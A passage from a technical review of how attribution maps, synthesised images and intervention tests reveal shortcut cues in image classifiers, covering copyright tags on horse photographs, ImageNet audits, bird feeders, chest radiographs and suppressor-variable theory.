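The tag forms two clusters, presumably because it is in a different part of the grid in upright photographs than in wide ones. SpRAy in this form compares where the relevance lies and has no information about what is there, so a tag that appeared in a different place in every photograph might not form a cluster.

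The researchers also clustered the photographs themselves and found no separate group for the tag, which covers only a few pixels. The deep network's maps for horses likewise formed one main group. Clustering the Fisher vector maps therefore revealed a pattern that was not apparent from the photographs alone.

### Water, sky and padding

In the Fisher vector maps for boats, most of the relevance fell on the water in the lower part of the picture. Boats that blocked the view of the water often received negative relevance, as if they were evidence against the class. When the researchers tested a photograph of a shipwreck on land, the classifier labelled it "aeroplane". For aeroplanes, the maps marked plain sky in the upper part of the photograph and gave negative relevance to whatever interrupted it, including parts of the aeroplane.

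Bach and colleagues had already measured this use of background with a ratio:

μ = (average relevance per pixel outside the object's box) / (average relevance per pixel inside it)

The boxes come with the collection and mark where each object is. The ratio was generally higher for the Fisher vector classifier than for the deep network, and it was particularly high for boats and aeroplanes. For sheep, the Fisher vector classifier had a low ratio because it used the texture of the wool, which lies inside the box, so a low ratio does not mean that a classifier has learned the object's shape.

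The deep network had its own shortcut, the padding of aeroplane photographs, which the researchers had missed when inspecting by eye. The network accepts only square images, so they had extended each photograph to a square by repeating the pixels at its edge. A photograph of an aeroplane in a clear sky gained smooth blue bands above and below. SpRAy found a small cluster of aeroplane maps with strong relevance on these bands.

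To test whether the network used the bands, the researchers made the photographs square in five other ways. They mirrored the content at the edge, cropped the photograph, or filled the bands with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. All five lowered the average aeroplane score of the aeroplane photographs, noise the most and sky blue the least. On photographs without an aeroplane, bands of a suitable plain colour raised the aeroplane score. This effect was larger for the roughly 3,800 wide photographs, with bands at the top and bottom, than for the roughly 900 upright ones, with bands at the sides.

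These results show that the padding affected the score, but the researchers do not say how many photographs changed class. They suggest that the network did not depend mainly on the border, because its ratio μ for aeroplanes was low. The padding may therefore be a cue that the network uses but hardly needs, like the arm that adds half a point to a dumbbell's score of 10.

The evidence from outside the maps varies a good deal between these findings.

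| Cue | Classifier and class | Evidence apart from the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright tag | Fisher vector, horse | Edits to a few pictures; higher recall on tagged photographs |
| Hurdles | Fisher vector, horse | Higher recall on photographs with hurdles, but the deep network's recall is higher too |
| Water | Fisher vector, boat | One shipwreck on land; a brief statement that removing the background hurts performance |
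| Plain sky | Fisher vector, aeroplane | None reported |
| Border padding | Deep network, aeroplane | Five alternatives, averaged over the test photographs |

Higher recall on photographs with hurdles is, alone, weak evidence that a classifier uses the hurdles. Both classifiers detected more of the horses in these photographs, but Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles, because the deep network's maps marked the horse and the rider's knees and not the hurdle. They attribute the network's higher recall to the pose of the horses, which the photographer often caught from the front in mid-jump. They report no test with the hurdles erased, so this explanation depends on the maps being right.

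### What the map itself established

The horse case involves three claims: that the map marked the tag, that the classifier relied on the tag, and that the map established this reliance. The evidence for each is different, and the distinction matters because Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found in *Feature salience* that LRP with the same settings also marks planted watermarks that carry no information about the class.

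The map marked the tag. The individual maps, the average map and the two SpRAy clusters all confirm this observation, which remains true regardless of what else such maps mark.

The edited pictures are the main evidence that the classifier relied on the tag, and the recall figures give some support. Erasing the tag might have damaged the horse photograph in some other way, but that cannot explain why the classifier labelled a car as a horse once the tag was added. None of this evidence uses a heatmap, so it would hold even if LRP maps turned out to be worthless. However, a few edited pictures cannot show how much the classifier relied on the tag on average.

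The weakest claim is that the attribution map established the classifier's reliance on the tag. If such maps mark any conspicuous tag, the map would have shown heat in the corner even if the classifier had ignored the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues also report that the heat disappeared when they erased the tag, but this does not support the claim, because there was no longer a tag to mark.

One piece of evidence in the map's favour is that the deep network's map of the same photograph did not mark the tag, and the edits confirmed that this network did not need it. The photograph alone therefore did not determine the maps. But the 2019 paper used different LRP rules for the two classifiers, and the Fisher vector maps are much coarser, so the difference in heat may come partly from the method. Clark and colleagues tested convolutional networks, so their result may not carry over fully to a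 Fisher vector classifier.

The other evidence is a test of the Fisher vector maps in general. For all 5,774 correct detections across the 20 classes, Bach and colleagues replaced up to 10,000 descriptors per photograph with random ones, starting with those that had the highest relevance. The score fell faster than when they replaced descriptors in random order, so the maps contain some information about what matters to the classifier. But random order is a weak baseline. Ranking descriptors by the contrast in their image patches might also beat it, even though that ranking ignores the classifier, because patches of empty sky would come last.

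The map is still useful as a lead. The image collection had been widely used for almost a decade, and apparently nobody had reported the tags until the researchers checked the corner that the map highlighted. A method that marked every conspicuous object would also have led them there, but with many false alarms to test and discard. The papers do not include a count of the marked cues that turned out to be harmless, so the horse case cannot be used to estimate how much of this extra work to expect.

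One could test how much the map showed about this classifier by training a second Fisher vector classifier on the same photographs with the tags erased. Its maps would then be computed for the original, tagged horses. If they still highlighted the corner, the first map would have looked much the same without any reliance on the tag. Otherwise, the first map would be evidence of that reliance by itself.

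## Audits of large image collections and medical systems

Researchers found the copyright tag in a fairly small collection. ImageNet has more than 100 times as many photographs, too many for anyone to inspect a heatmap for each one. To search a collection this large, researchers use a program to select a small number of pictures, which they then judge by eye. The selection method determines which shortcuts they can notice.

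### Choosing what people look at

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended SpRAy, the program that sorts heatmaps into clusters, so that it could rank all the ImageNet classes. For each class, the extended program groups the LRP maps in several ways and calculates how distinct the groups are:

τ = (1/|K|) Σ R(C), summed over the groupings C in K

K is the set of groupings. R(C) is large when the groups are far apart relative to the spread of the maps within each group. A high τ suggests that the network recognises some photographs of the class differently from the rest.

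To check the ranking, the researchers looked for suspicious cues by hand in 103 classes: the 20 with the highest τ, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. They then calculated the AUC, the probability that a class with a suspicious cue ranks above a class without one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was high among the top 20 classes and close to chance in the other two groups. Some of the 20 lowest classes also contained a suspicious cue, so a low τ does not rule one out.

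Many of the cues resemble the horse tag. Photographs of garbage trucks had a watermark in the corner, and photographs of cartons had Chinese characters across the middle. One group of laptop pictures showed the same computer-drawn lid with different patterns on it. The cue for "swimming trunks" was harder to find. The groups for this class were most distinct when the program used relevance from a layer inside the network instead of the pixels, and the two most distinct groups contained ordinary swimming trunks. Only the third of the 32 groups pointed to bare male upper bodies, so a person who stopped after the first group would have missed the cue.

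Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, selected neurons instead of heatmaps. They used a network with adversarial training, which means that it learned from photographs with small alterations designed to mislead it. Neurons in such a network tend to respond to things that people can name. The researchers took the last layer before the class scores, which has 2,048 neurons, and calculated how much each neuron contributes to a class on average:

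importance of neuron j for class c = w_cj × (average output of neuron j)

Here w_cj is the neuron's weight in the class score, and the average covers the training photographs that the network assigns to the class. The researchers kept the five most important neurons for each of 232 classes, giving 1,160 class-neuron pairs.

Five crowd workers judged each pair of a class and a neuron. They saw the five photographs that activated the neuron most, heatmaps of where it responded, and versions of the photographs altered to activate it more strongly. The altered versions sometimes clarified what the neuron responded to when the heatmap was ambiguous. In one photograph of a cougar behind wires, the heatmap covered both, but the altered version amplified only the wires. For 160 pairs, in 93 classes, most of the workers decided that the neuron responded to a separate object or the background. For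 "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", they decided this about all five neurons.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, inspected all 1,000 classes. They used combinations of neurons, called components, instead of single neurons. A machine learning researcher looked at ten components per class, which took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in total. The researcher marked 337 components as spurious, and a second labeller rejected 15 of them.

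| Audit | What people inspected | What they judged spurious | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anders and colleagues | 103 classes, to check the ranking | At least ten cues in eight classes, described as examples | The researchers |
| Singla and Feizi | 1,160 neurons in 232 classes | 160 neurons in 93 classes | A majority of five crowd workers |
| Neuhaus and colleagues | 10,000 components in 1,000 classes | 322 components in 233 classes | Two labellers, who had to agree |

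About 14% of the neurons and 3% of the components counted as spurious, but the two rates measure different things. The crowd workers decided only whether a neuron responded to something other than the object. Neuhaus and colleagues looked for cues strong enough to make the classifier predict the class when the object is absent, which they call harmful spurious features.

### Hummingbirds and bird feeders

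The hummingbird class shows how the components work. The last step of the network multiplies the output φ_j(x) of each neuron by its weight w_j for the class and adds up the results. If ψ_j(x) = w_j φ_j(x) is the contribution of neuron j, the class score is

S(x) = b + Σ_j ψ_j(x)

where b is a constant. These contributions vary between hummingbird photographs, and some of them vary together. If several neurons respond to a bird feeder, they all contribute more when there is one in the photograph. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the directions v₁, v₂ and so on along which the contributions vary most, all at right angles to each other. The number of points that component l adds to the class score is

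α_l(x) = (Σ_j v_lj) × [ v_l · (ψ(x) − ψ̄) ]

where ψ̄ is the average of ψ over the hummingbird photographs. Adding all the α_l(x) to a constant gives back S(x) exactly. Suppose there are only two neurons, v is (0.6, 0.8), and a photograph's contributions exceed the average by 3 and 4 points. The entries of v sum to 1.4 and the product in square brackets is 5, so α is 7, which is the whole excess.

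Neuhaus and colleagues then synthesised a picture for each of the 128 components with the most variation. They started from a plain grey image and changed it within a fixed limit to make α_l as large as possible. They used an adversarially trained network because the same search on an ordinary network produces meaningless noise. The method therefore needs no separate penalty to make the picture legible, so one of the doubts about the dumbbell's arm does not apply here. For each class, the labellers saw the ten components whose pictures the network assigned to that class with the highest confidence.

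The picture for the second hummingbird component showed a feeder and no hummingbird. The five training photographs with the highest α for this component also showed feeders. Grad-CAM heatmaps, computed from a late layer of the network, highlighted the feeder rather than the bird. The labellers marked a component as spurious only when all three signs were present. The researchers also checked the training photographs and found a feeder in about 15% of them and part of one in another 15%.

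Next, the researchers looked for photographs with a feeder and no hummingbird. They sorted the 9 million pictures in the public OpenImages collection by α and examined the top 625 that the network labelled "hummingbird". They kept a picture only if it contained no hummingbird and three ordinary ImageNet networks also labelled it "hummingbird". Many of the 77 remaining pictures showed red flowers, which parts of a feeder imitate, so the network may be responding to something red and flower-like. Because OpenImages has few pictures of feeders, the researchers added some from Flickr. Two of the photographs they print show bees on a feeder, and all four networks labelled both "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

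These photographs show that the cue can be enough on its own, but not how often it is, because the researchers kept only pictures that the networks got wrong. In a smaller check that avoids this problem, the researchers collected ten photographs of feeders without consulting any network. Their network labelled six of them "hummingbird", with an average probability of 0.57 for the class.

They repeated the check after an intervention inside the network. Whenever the feeder component added points to the hummingbird score, they subtracted those points:

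S_fixed(x) = S(x) − Σ max(α_l(x), 0), summed over the spurious components

The number of feeders labelled "hummingbird" fell from six to three, and the average probability fell to 0.13. The same correction reduced the number of American flags labelled "flagpole" from seven out of ten to none. Across ImageNet, accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 56.8%.

The feeder is therefore a real shortcut, and the evidence for it is much better than for the dumbbell's arm. That evidence includes a count of feeders in the training photographs, new photographs without the bird, and a correction that removes part of the effect. According to Neuhaus and colleagues, the network learned to recognise both hummingbirds and the feeder; they do not suggest that it needs the feeder. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the shortcut, because in the ImageNet photographs this type of feeder appears only with hummingbirds.

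### Testing the other finds

Neuhaus and colleagues collected photographs that contained the cue but not the object for 100 of their 322 components, with 75 for each. Two people confirmed this for every photograph, and at least two of four networks had to give the wrong answer. The evidence for the other 222 components is mainly the two labellers' reading of the pictures. The 100 confirmed cases vary widely in severity. For "puck", the network labelled every photograph without a puck as "puck". The researchers explain that a puck is tiny or invisible in most of the training photographs, so the network learned to recognise the players and the rink but not the puck.

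Singla and Feizi tested the features they had found by adding noise to the region that a neuron responds to. For a photograph x, a heatmap m with values between 0 and 1, and random noise z, the altered photograph is x + σ(z ⊙ m), where ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel and σ sets the strength of the noise. They avoided black patches, which are unlike anything in the training photographs. A standard network recognised 95.4% of the photographs of drakes. Noise on the water and other regions that the workers had judged spurious lowered this figure by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on parts of the bird, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

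Drakes are an extreme case. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious neuron, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some region of the object. This criterion is lenient because each class has several pairs of regions and only one pair has to meet it. Over all the classes, noise on spurious regions and noise on the object lowered the accuracy of the four networks tested by about the same amount. Singla and Feizi conclude that the networks do not distinguish between the two. However, noise does not remove the water, and a noisy background could cause mistakes by disrupting the network's processing of the whole image, even if the network never used the water as evidence for a drake. Neuhaus and colleagues make the related objection that these tests do not show whether any of the cues could trigger the class alone.

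Pasting a cue into other photographs is a more direct test. Anders and colleagues cut several of their cues out of ImageNet photographs, pasted each one into all the test photographs of 100 classes, and measured the accuracy.

| Cue | Effect of pasting it into every photograph |
|---|---|
| Cutting pattern of a jigsaw puzzle | Accuracy collapsed |
| Chinese characters from carton photographs | Clear loss, which retraining partly repaired |
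| Mannequin's head from photographs of stoles | Smaller loss, which retraining slightly reduced |
| Watermark from garbage truck photographs | Little change |
| Small watermark in the bottom right corner of carton photographs | Little change |
| Rounded corners from photographs of stoles | Little change |

The garbage truck result surprised the researchers, because the LRP maps had assigned a lot of relevance to that watermark. The watermark could be a false alarm, but the test is not sensitive enough to establish this, because a cue can raise the score of its class without changing the predicted class. It would be better to measure how much the watermark changes the "garbage truck" score, compared with another watermark of the same size.

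In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) measured how Chinese watermarks affect class scores. Earlier work had linked these watermarks only to the carton class. They took 998 ImageNet photographs and added a random string of seven Chinese characters at a random position in each. They made three more sets with Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits. They then ran all the photographs through 20 widely used networks and calculated an AUC for every class, which measures how well the class score separates the watermarked photographs from the originals. An AUC of 1 means that every watermarked photograph scored higher than every original, and 0 means the reverse.

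Chinese characters had a much stronger effect than the other scripts. They raised the scores of classes such as "carton", "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have little to do with Chinese writing. Latin letters mostly raised the scores of classes where text is expected, such as "web site" and "book jacket". The number of classes sensitive to Chinese characters varied between networks and reached 285 of 1,000 in GoogLeNet.

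The figure of 285 includes scores that reliably fall as well as scores that reliably rise, so it is not a count of shortcuts. A falling score may only mean that the network has learned to associate the characters with other classes. A score can also change without changing the network's answer. However, according to Bykov and colleagues, an earlier study found that adding transparent Chinese watermarks to ImageNet's validation photographs lowered accuracy by 10.6% on average.

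The search by Anders and colleagues linked Chinese characters to one class. Bykov and colleagues, who already suspected this cue, tested it directly, without heatmaps or synthesised images, and found several other classes linked to it. This suggests that a search through pictures can miss some of the classes a cue affects.

### Larger training sets and models without labels

All these cues come from networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Newer networks are often trained on a much larger collection first, and some of those collections have separate labels for feeders or flags. Neuhaus and colleagues tested dozens of networks on their photographs. For each class, they calculated the AUC, which measures how reliably a network gives photographs of the class a higher probability than photographs with only the cue. They then averaged the AUC over the 100 classes. A network unaffected by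 the cues should have an average of 1.

| Network | Training | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training, used for the search | ImageNet | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | A larger ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, then ImageNet | 0.910 |
| ViT-L based on CLIP | 2 billion captioned pictures, then ImageNet | 0.912 |

More training data helped but did not solve the problem. The averages also slightly overstate how well the newer networks perform, because the test uses photographs that fooled at least two of four particular networks, all trained on ImageNet alone, and was not selected for the mistakes of networks outside that group. A network can also have a high AUC and still give many wrong answers. One large network reached 0.93 for "quill" but still labelled more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting without a quill as "quill". It was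 only slightly less confident about them than about real quills. The comparison includes no network released after 2023, so it does not show how current models would perform.

Shortcuts can also pass from one network to another. Many developers keep the layers of a network trained on ImageNet fixed and train only a new final layer for their own task. When Bykov and colleagues did this for a different collection of photographs, some of the new classes responded to Chinese characters. Removing the 0.5% of neurons most sensitive to the characters greatly reduced this response, and removing up to 10% did not significantly change accuracy.

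Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) found that models trained without class labels can learn shortcuts, known as Clever Hans effects. Such a model typically learns which pictures resemble each other, and it can treat a watermark that many pictures share as a resemblance. A classifier built on this model may then use the watermark as a cue.

### Skin lesions

Shortcuts matter more in medical systems than in classifiers of birds and laptops. Anders and colleagues examined a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into diagnoses, using the public ISIC 2019 collection. Some photographs show a colourful plaster next to the lesion, and these all belong to the largest class, benign moles. If the network associates plasters with benign moles, it could miss a cancer that has a plaster beside it.

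Researchers already knew about the plasters, so this tested a suspected cue. Anders and colleagues calculated a direction in the network's activations that represents plasters, much as Kim and colleagues had done for arms. They then shifted the activations of all the photographs in that direction. At one of the later layers, the average probability of the correct diagnosis fell from 0.97 to 0.11, and the probability of a benign mole rose from 0.51 to 0.94. Blocking the direction restored almost exactly the original values.

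This shows that the direction favours the benign diagnosis, but a real plaster may move the activations much less. The direction may also represent other features that the photographs with plasters share. Heatmaps of the direction are some evidence against this, since at this layer they marked the plasters and left the lesions largely unmarked. A stronger test would be to paste plasters into photographs of cancers and count how many diagnoses change.

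### COVID-19 in chest radiographs

Early in the pandemic, many groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest radiographs with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way, with the same type of data. They examined these networks using both attribution maps and generated images, then tested some of the cues they found by editing radiographs.

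The data made shortcuts almost inevitable. The 408 radiographs of patients with COVID-19 came from an online collection of figures from scientific papers and pictures from websites, while the 112,120 radiographs without COVID-19 came from one hospital in the United States. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the lettering, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. For comparison, the researchers assembled a second dataset in which both groups came from the Valencia region of Spain, though the radiographs without COVID-19 still came from a single hospital and a different period.

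Networks trained on the first dataset did well on new radiographs from that dataset but, according to the researchers, lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish radiographs. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on their own dataset and poorly on the other, so collecting all the radiographs in one region had not removed the problem.

The researchers tested several other explanations for the drop. It was the same in simpler networks, which might have been less prone to learning shortcuts. It also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish radiograph as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They tested this because the two datasets might have defined COVID-19 differently, since a picture in a scientific paper is more likely to show visible signs of the disease than one chosen because of a positive laboratory test.

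The attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but they also often highlighted laterality markers, the letters that identify the left or right side of the body. The style of these markers differed between sources. The maps also highlighted arrows and other annotations that occurred only in the online collection, as well as the image edges, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart and the shoulders. Radiologists don't routinely use the edges, diaphragm or heart outline to assess COVID-19, but all three can reflect how the patient was positioned.

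DeGrave and colleagues generated the images with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network alters images, another tries to tell the altered images from real ones, and each improves by training against the other. They trained the GANs to make radiographs without COVID-19 look as if they came from the COVID-19 group, and the reverse. Unlike synthesised class images, these images don't depend on the classifier, because the GANs learned only from the two sets of radiographs. They therefore show how the two groups differ, whether or not the classifier uses those differences.

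| Feature | Attribution maps | Generated radiographs |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Sometimes marked | Became more or less opaque on both sides |
| Laterality markers | Often marked | Often appeared or disappeared |
| Arrows and annotations | Marked | Often appeared or disappeared |
| Edges of the image | Marked | Became lighter or darker |

The two methods agreed on the main shortcuts. The maps came from the classifiers, so they contain information about what the classifiers used. The generated radiographs showed how each region changed, which a heatmap cannot show. In the lungs, for example, the GANs changed the opacity, which a radiologist would also look at.

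The agreement between the generated images and the attribution maps does not prove that the classifiers relied on the markers. The GANs would alter the markers even if the classifiers ignored them, and a map that tends to highlight conspicuous objects would highlight them too. The researchers therefore passed the generated radiographs to the classifiers, which reliably gave the opposite answer. This shows that the changes together include most of what the classifiers used, but it does not show which changes mattered.

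Editing single features gave clearer evidence. The researchers swapped the laterality markers between a radiograph with COVID-19 and one without. A marker in the style of the COVID-19 group raised the predicted odds of the disease, and a marker in the other style lowered them. Control swaps of random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the shoulder region to the top border of the image, where it appears in many of the COVID-19 radiographs, also raised the predicted odds.

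DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance. Half of the performance disappeared on outside data, and they argue that part of the rest may also come from shortcuts. A network can recognise a patient's sex equally well at any hospital, so if more men than women have COVID-19 in both datasets, sex will help the network in both. The patient's position could help in the same way, because it differed similarly between patients with and without COVID-19 in both datasets. A good result at an outside hospital therefore does not rule out a shortcut. However, the ability to recognise a patient's sex does not show that the COVID-19 networks used it, so the conclusion that disease signs account for only a minority of performance is less certain than the finding that half was lost on outside data.

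Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied a network that detected pneumonia in chest radiographs but performed better at some hospitals than others. According to Neuhaus and colleagues, the network had learned to identify which hospital a radiograph came from.

### The missing denominator

These audits count the shortcuts they found, but they cannot calculate what fraction of all shortcuts their methods missed. That would require a complete list of the shortcuts the network uses, and nobody has one for a network trained on ordinary photographs.

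Such a list would be hard to produce even with unlimited time, because a cue can be a combination of properties that has no name. Singla and Feizi also point out that heatmaps and altered pictures may not reveal cues without a definite location, such as a person's gender. The list's length would depend on how strong a cue must be to count. A cue that barely raises the score might be on a list of everything the network uses, but not on a list of cues that can trigger the class on their own.

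The audits' own results suggest that their lists of spurious cues are incomplete. Singla and Feizi inspected five neurons per class and found that the fourth and fifth were spurious more often than the more important ones. They infer that a thorough search may need to go beyond five, and acknowledge that their list may not cover every spurious cue.

Neuhaus and colleagues compared their 100 confirmed classes with an extension of Singla and Feizi's audit to all of ImageNet, which reported 630 spurious features in 357 classes. The extended audit reported no spurious features for 46 of the 100 classes, including "hummingbird" and "dumbbell". A feeder is visible in 15% of the "hummingbird" training photographs. The inclusion of "dumbbell" among the 46 does not by itself mean that its cue was an arm.

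The comparison also suggests that the misses came from overlap between neurons. In the hummingbird class, the five most important neurons all responded to similar photographs, so the workers saw much the same thing five times. Components at right angles to each other are more varied. The workers' judgements were also sometimes inconsistent. For "groom", four neurons had nearly identical photographs and heatmaps, but the majority called three spurious and one a part of the object.

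The total number of classes with a shortcut can be estimated the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch, releasing it, and checking what share of a second catch has marks. The extended audit found something in 54 of the 100 classes that Neuhaus and colleagues had confirmed. If it found the same share of all classes with a shortcut, the 357 classes where it found something would imply a total of about 660 out of 1,000.

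The estimate of 660 rests on doubtful assumptions. Both audits searched the same layer of similar networks, so they probably tend to find and miss the same cues, which would make the true total higher. But some of the 357 classes may be false alarms, which would make it lower. The 100 classes were not a random sample, and the two audits may have found different cues in a class they both flagged. The overlap is also not very impressive, since 357 classes picked at random would have included about 36 of the 100. The estimate is therefore too uncertain to use as a denominator, but probably neither list is close to complete.

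The rate of false alarms is also uncertain. Measuring it would require testing every find, or at least a random sample. Neuhaus and colleagues tested 100 of their 322 finds, but they chose which ones, and each one needed enough photographs that already fooled the networks.

For medical systems, researchers may be able to estimate how much a search for shortcuts has missed without listing every shortcut. The drop in performance at an outside hospital includes the effect of all the cues that work only at the original one, known or unknown. Researchers could remove the cues they have found, for instance by erasing the markers and annotations from all the radiographs, then retrain the network and measure how much the drop shrinks. If it shrank by a third, the search would have accounted for about a third of the problem. The remaining drop would include the effects of missed shortcuts and of any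 real differences between the hospitals' patients. The method would not detect cues that work at both hospitals.

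## What theory says the two methods can and cannot show

The audits lacked a complete list of the cues each classifier used. If a classifier is small enough to write in one line, its formula gives that list, so one can work out exactly what each method would show.

### A dumbbell score with two terms

Suppose that a classifier reduces each photograph to two numbers, which measure how strongly a dumbbell and an arm appear in it, and that

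score = 2 × object + 1 × arm

Synthesis needs a limit, or the search would increase both numbers forever. One option is to fix the length of the input, so that object² + arm² = 1. The best input then points in the same direction as the weights (2, 1), which gives (0.894, 0.447). The arm makes up 20% of the squared length (0.447² ≈ 0.2), so a viewer would probably notice it.

Now suppose that the classifier recognises the dumbbell by eleven features, each with a weight of 2. The squared weights, including the arm's, add up to 45, and the arm's share falls to 1/45, or about 2.2%. The arm would be barely visible in the synthesised image, but removing an arm of strength 1 from a photograph would still lower the score by one point. Synthesis therefore shows how the arm compares with the other features that raise the score, but not how much the score would drop without it.

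A cue can also be faint in a synthesised image because it is spread over many pixels. Suppose there is again one object feature, but the arm's single point comes from 100 pixels with a weight of 0.01 each. Together they make up only 0.25% of the squared length, although erasing all of them still lowers the score by one point. Water or grass is therefore easier to miss in a synthesised image than a compact cue of equal value, such as a tag.

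When the arm is present, gradient times input credits each of this classifier's cues with the amount the score would fall if that cue were removed. If both cues have strength 1, the object gets two points and the arm gets one. However, the arm gets zero on every image without an arm. Integrated gradients can give a missing arm a nonzero attribution if the baseline contains arms. With an average photograph as the baseline, in which the arm has strength 0.8, a bare dumbbell gets −0.8 for the missing arm.

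### A feature that cancels noise

A cue with a positive weight is evidence for the class in the dumbbell example, but not in general. Let feature A be the class signal plus noise, and let feature B be the same noise alone. The ideal score is A − B, which leaves only the class signal. B's weight is as large in size as A's, although B by itself contains no information about the class. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

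*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes an example from brain recordings in which one channel picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another picks up only the heartbeat. In the paper's next example, one channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the other 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one, which raises the correlation to 0.92.

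Clark and colleagues suggest that a watermark could act as a suppressor in photographs. For example, a translucent watermark might cover part of an animal and part of a plain background. A network could cancel the watermark's effect by subtracting the brightness of the background (B) from that of the animal (A). If the class signal is 1 and the watermark adds 3, then A = 4, B = 3 and the score is 1. Gradient times input gives 4 to A and −3 to B, so a heatmap of absolute values puts 43% of the heat on B, even though B contains no class signal. Synthesis has the same problem because the unit-length input with the highest score is (0.707, −0.707), which has half of its squared length on B.

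An intervention test gives different results here depending on how much of the watermark it erases. Erasing the watermark only from the background raises the score from 1 to 4, because the network no longer subtracts anything. Erasing all of it leaves the score at 1. Both results are correct, but a researcher who tried only the second edit would conclude that the network ignores the watermark.

How much credit a suppressor gets depends on how cleanly it measures the noise. If B also has its own noise, with the same variance as the shared noise, its best weight shrinks from −1 to −0.5. If B's own noise has nine times the variance of the shared noise, the weight is only −0.1. The algebra therefore doesn't show how common strong suppressors are in photographs.

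### Use by the model and association in the data

Haufe and colleagues distinguish between extracting a brain signal accurately and finding which parts of the brain produce it. Classifier weights are useful to the designer of a brain-computer interface, who needs accurate extraction and should use the heartbeat channel if it helps. The same weights could mislead a surgeon who needs to know where the signal is produced in order to decide where to cut.

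For linear classifiers, they derive a formula that converts weights into what the surgeon needs:

a ∝ Σ w

Here w is the list of weights, Σ is the table of covariances between the features, and a measures how each feature varies with the classifier's output. In the example with A and B, a is positive for A and zero for B. But a does not measure whether the classifier uses a feature either. If a dumbbell classifier ignores arms, but arms usually appear with dumbbells, a is still positive for arms.

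In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), Wilming, Budding and colleagues define an important feature as one that statistically depends on the class. They tested popular attribution methods on artificial data with suppressors and found that many did poorly. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) treats this dependence as a necessary condition for importance. A researcher who asks only what the model computes would judge the same maps differently, because the model uses the suppressor even though it is statistically independent of the class. Much of the disagreement over attribution methods comes from applying these two different standards.

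| Cue that a map marks | Does the classifier use it? | Is it associated with the class? | Judged by use | Judged by association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright tag on horses | Yes | Yes | Correct | Acceptable |
| Suppressor | Yes | No | Correct | Error |
| Arm that the classifier ignores | No | Yes | Error | Acceptable |
| Logo unrelated to the class, which the classifier ignores | No | No | Error | Error |

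The entry in the last column is "acceptable" because association is only a necessary condition. A program that correlated pixels with labels without using the classifier could satisfy it. A shortcut that affects a classifier has to meet both standards, so neither is enough on its own for finding shortcuts.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that methods which credit suppressors cannot be used to answer questions about confounding, and that experts cannot straightforwardly use them to validate a model. An expert might reject a sound model because the map marks something irrelevant to the diagnosis. The distinction between shortcuts and suppressors also matters when repairing a model, because removing a shortcut should help it on new data, while removing a suppressor can make it worse.

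The objection is much weaker when the researcher can inspect the training photographs. Once a map highlights a cue, the researcher can count how often it appears with each class, as Neuhaus and colleagues did with bird feeders. A suppressor would be about equally common in every class. But counting requires the training data and a cue that someone can name. Other researchers are trying to correct the maps themselves, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) addresses non-linear models, where the formula above does not apply.

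### Different networks, identical pictures

Even if we judge a map only by whether it shows what a network uses, it may not show what happens when someone removes the arm. For example, two networks might each respond to a dumbbell and an arm, with each cue ranging in strength from 0 to 1. One network needs both cues, and the other needs only one.

| | Needs both | Needs either |
|---|---|---|
| Score | object × arm | object + arm − object × arm |
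| Score of the empty image | 0 | 0 |
| Score with both cues at full strength | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients for that image (black baseline) | 0.5 for each cue | 0.5 for each cue |
| Score after removing the arm | 0 | 1 |

The maps are identical, but one network fails completely on a bare dumbbell and the other is unaffected. A synthesised image could show a dumbbell with an arm in both cases. (A bare dumbbell ties for the highest score in the second network, but a tiny bonus for each cue would break the tie in favour of showing both.)

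Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their main theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the change in score from the baseline. Linearity means, in effect, that when a score is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, the method credits each feature with its own term. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

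The theorem also assumes that the family of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet, and that the baseline leaves some room outside the range of changes the user asks about. Take any rule that looks at the attributions and decides whether the score depends on a cue within that range. Let its sensitivity be the lowest rate at which it correctly answers "yes", over all the models where the score does depend on the cue. Let its specificity be the lowest rate at which it correctly answers "no", over all the models where it does not. Then

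sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

No rule can guarantee more than this limit, which a coin toss reaches with 0.5 for each and a rule that always answers "yes" reaches with 1 and 0.

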